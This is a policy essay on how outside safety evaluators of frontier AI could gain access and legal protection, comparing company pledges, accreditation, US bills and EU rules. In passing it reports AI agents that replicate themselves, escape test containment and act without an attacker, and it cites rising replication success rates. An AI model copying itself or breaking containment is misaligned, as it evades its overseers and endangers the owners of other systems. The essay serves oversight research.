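Speed is the best argument for leaving the rules to the companies. Anthropic's chief executive promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and METR's staff were working inside the company the next month. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a bill that three members of Congress are drafting, would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.

Models change a lot in that time. In Air and colleagues' replication tests, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% of runs to 81% in nine months. A legislator writing containment rules for the first of those models would have planned for an agent that rarely succeeded, and the rules would have taken effect when agents usually did.

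Companies can also offer more than a cautious lawmaker would demand. Anthropic, for example, gave METR laptops and office space, though no law required it. And a law can require things that nobody yet knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

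However, companies can withdraw voluntary commitments as quickly as they make them. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic safety research in 2024 and now bans "unsolicited safety testing". Also in 2024, Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies on outside research until a government forced them to. So the companies have adapted quickly for embedded evaluators, whom they choose, but slowly for other outside researchers.

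Voluntary commitments also don't bind companies that decline to make them. For this reason, California senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors at every AI company. He wrote this the day after OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's agreements two months later were narrower, which supports his argument.

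### Professional standards

A company that receives a request for access has no good way to tell a serious tester from a careless one. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for judging which outside evaluators were trustworthy, or in what areas. Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testing has settled rules for whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that when he found a flaw in an AI system, he wrote a paper and posted it online.

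Accreditation would solve part of this problem. A professional body could examine evaluators, publish a list of those who passed, and remove anyone who broke its rules. It could also act faster than a legislature. After the summer's break-ins, for example, it could have told all its members within weeks to check that their test machines couldn't reach the internet. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, already sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, and the risk of losing accreditation would give evaluators a reason to meet them.

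Some supporters of this approach want the government to license private firms that compete for work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that such a market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from the government institutes. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't just pay CAISI, its own testing centre, to run the tests because they don't exist yet.

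The Institute for Security and Technology uses the same fact to argue against rushing into mandatory audits. Both arguments could be right. Several competing firms may well invent better tests than one agency would, but until they do, a certificate from any of them won't mean much.

The bigger worry is that the verifiers' customers would be the companies they examine, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks that issued mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

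Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the threat works only if somebody discovers the failure, and a verifier that missed a behaviour occurring in 1% of runs might not be caught for years.

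### Statute

A statute can create a right of access that a company can't cancel. Unlike a company's safe harbor, it can also bind prosecutors and the owners of other systems.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups argued for legislation in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups called the companies' recent commitments a step forward, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want mandatory, independent audits under safety standards that the government sets.

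A law can give researchers legal protection without access, or access without legal protection. Portugal's new hacking law protects researchers from prosecution but doesn't require any company to give them access. An audit law requires a company to give a chosen auditor access but changes nothing for everyone else.

Klyman and colleagues wanted the US Congress to protect outside researchers by extending a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to generative AI. The bill would have created a safe harbor for research on social media. They also drafted an amendment to expand the Defense Department's AI bug bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors in addition to security vulnerabilities". Under that amendment, a researcher could have reported an agent that copied itself with no attacker involved, but only if the department was adopting the model.

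A statute can also leave researchers worse off. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that nothing in the bill made the override depend on the new federal duties. If a court had struck down the duties, the override could have survived, leaving neither the federal duties nor the state laws in force.

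### What the EU code promises evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is somewhere between a voluntary commitment and a law. It sets out one way for companies to comply with the AI Act, but they may choose another, and Meta declined to sign. The Act itself is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

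The code's final version does protect some researchers from legal action. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. A company can avoid this requirement by making an equally safe model available. Signatories must publish how they select evaluators, and can't train on an evaluator's inputs and outputs without explicit consent.

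Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. This covers both of the safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. An evaluator must meet five conditions:

- keep the model available to others
- handle sensitive data responsibly
- avoid endangering public safety
- not use the findings to coerce anyone
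- follow the company's disclosure policy

That policy must allow publication within 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a longer delay is justified because publishing would raise the risk. That limit is close to CERT/CC's 45 days and much better than Anthropic's bug bounty rule, which has no deadline.

The public-safety condition matters most for tests of autonomous behaviour. An evaluator who ran a replicating agent with open internet access could, and probably should, lose the protection.

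The code's protection for uninvited researchers is less clear. The promise appears in the same measure as the criteria for selecting evaluators, so the natural reading is that it protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted. On that reading, OpenAI, which signed the code, can keep its ban on "unsolicited" testing without breaking its promise. A researcher could apply to become an evaluator, but the promise would not protect her if OpenAI turned her down.

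The code also isn't a contract with researchers, so an evaluator whose account a signatory closed in retaliation probably couldn't sue under the code alone to get it back. She could complain to the EU's AI Office, which might treat the closure as evidence that the company wasn't complying with the Act. Still, as of December 2026, the code is the clearest promise on outside testing that several frontier developers have made to a regulator.

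### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Companies pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the White House has begun to treat the accord as more binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

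A company would be unwise to ignore that deadline. In June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models with little warning, and Hashim and colleagues say the administration now, in effect, requires approval before release. So a pledge can have force without a statute when the government has other ways to hurt a company. But that force depends on the president's continued interest, and nothing known about the accord gives evaluators a right they could enforce themselves.

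The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. "Where appropriate" leaves each company free to decide that a particular model doesn't need outside testing. The call is mainly useful as a sign of what governments and companies might later agree to make binding.

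### What Illinois will require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Illinois law, SB 315, differs from the others by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster reports that large developers must undergo annual audits from 2028.

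An audit needn't involve testing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, which also requires annual audits, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, explains any departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. If the framework said that staff would run 50 replication tests and they ran 50, the company could pass, even if 500 were needed to catch the behaviour.

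Audits can still find problems that outside tests miss. An auditor with the company's records could discover that staff had skipped the tests, or had switched off a monitor for three weeks. Under the FRONTIER text, the auditor gets timely access to the records, systems and staff reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company may forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying anything, which makes it hard for anyone else to check the work later.

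### Four American proposals

By 5 December 2026, three bills on frontier AI were competing for support in Congress and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own, but none had become law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Targeted News Service carried both announcements.

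| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who may evaluate | Who licenses them | What uninvited researchers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee, revised version published | Private verifiers and auditors | The Commerce Department licenses the verifiers | A confidential channel for reporting incidents (July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December | Private verifiers | A new Commerce regulator oversees the system | No known protection |
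| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside companies | No licence needed, as they work for the government | No known protection |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, with changes promised | Independent evaluators, whom companies may pay | Nobody, but evaluators register with Commerce | No known protection |

The FRONTIER Act would create the most elaborate market for private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version required a verifier only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a question on which two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

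The penalties would make it much harder for developers to refuse access. A developer that broke the verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so shutting a verifier out for a year might cost $365 million. By contrast, if Anthropic took back its laptops, METR could only complain publicly.

The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues explain that no advanced model could be released without approval. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe its rules as a floor that states can build on.

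The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the rule covered tests by outside evaluators, it could help someone like the GitHub volunteer in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Developers would then probably want much more control over how outsiders test.

Anthropic's draft bill is the most lenient on developers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws, although The Next Web reported that Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

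Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could therefore wait more than a month before reporting it. The July FRONTIER text avoids this delay by starting its own 72-hour period when the verifier concludes that the risk is imminent.

All four proposals offer very little to the researcher with two rented servers. The July FRONTIER text would let any "member of the public" send the Commerce Department a confidential report of a critical safety incident, but it would require officials to review only developers' reports. It would also require every frontier developer to publish a way for individuals to contact it. Its nine sections include no protection against being sued or losing an account. Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no such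 protection in the other two bills either.

This is partly because Congress is responding to a different problem. The summer's incidents made legislators worry about what companies can't see or won't admit, and an auditor with inside access seems the obvious remedy. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can't inspect a training run, but she can study how the released product behaves for as long as she likes, without the company choosing her. None of the proposals would stop a company from closing her account for doing so.

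### Should a public body vet researchers?

A public body could vet outside researchers and arrange their access to models. Researchers would apply to this body, and companies would have to accept anyone it approved.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help to fund them and assign auditors to companies. The federation complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That overstates the problem, because Palisade and the Fudan team chose for themselves what to test, but it is nearly true of evaluations that require access inside a company. If the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

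Like the British accreditation plans, vetting clearly disadvantages unknown researchers, because a panel will feel safer approving a professor than a hobbyist with a strange idea. Supporters can reply that the panel should judge the experiment more than the applicant. A hobbyist who wanted to run a replication test could show her firewall rules, her list of permitted addresses and her method of stopping the agent.

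I think that reply works for dangerous tests but not for harmless ones.

Nobody should need a panel's approval to give an agent a maintenance task on two isolated machines and watch what it does. If legal protection depended on vetting, a researcher who skipped the application could have less protection than she has today, because a company could point out that she hadn't used the proper route.

Another objection is that established organisations would shape the accreditation rules to suit themselves. AI companies employ many of the people who understand these tests, so any committee writing the rules will want their advice. Established evaluators also have an interest in rules that keep competitors out. Requiring every evaluator to have staff on call at all hours, for example, would exclude most of their small competitors, even though it sounds responsible.

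Supporters can point to some remedies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for published criteria for the "trusted partners" in a presidential order on frontier AI, which would at least let rejected applicants see which requirement they failed. The July FRONTIER text requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, though a report can only expose a problem, not fix it.

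A practical examination might help more. The public body could ask each applicant to find the out-of-scope actions in a set of transcripts, only some of which contain any. It could then have her set up a test environment and try to break out of it. Incumbents would find it harder to skew this exam in their own favour than a requirement for ten years' experience, and an unknown researcher could pass it.

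The public body also needs independence from politicians. CAISI, now called CAISSI, would be a natural broker in the United States, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been answering informally to a White House office. A researcher whose findings embarrassed a company the administration favours might reasonably worry that the White House would see her application.

### Europe's experience with vetted access

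The European Union already runs a similar system for social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

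If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to accept these objections. This is the main advantage over the embedded evaluators' agreements, in which the company rules on its own objections.

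Under the Act, researchers seeking access to data that is already public don't have to belong to a research organisation or be vetted by the regulator, though they must meet most of the other conditions. An AI law could similarly require vetting for access to model internals and versions with reduced safeguards, but protect tests run through ordinary accounts even if the researchers haven't been vetted.

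The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, but the route for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That same month, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data independently, such as by scraping. The duty to give them access had applied to X for more than two years by then, but X hadn't changed its terms. Without the Act, though, those terms would have stood, because the Commission would have had nothing to enforce.

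A three-year wait would be much worse for research on AI models, because a company may replace its latest model within three months, while posts from 2022 are still worth studying in 2025. A broker for AI research would therefore have to approve a researcher and a type of test in advance, so that she could test each new model on the day it came out.

The broker would also have to check the containment of agents that can break into servers. The European regulators don't have this job, because the platform data that sociologists download may leak but can't break into other systems. Few national regulators employ people who could check containment. The UK AI Security Institute does, and even its own containment failed in July.
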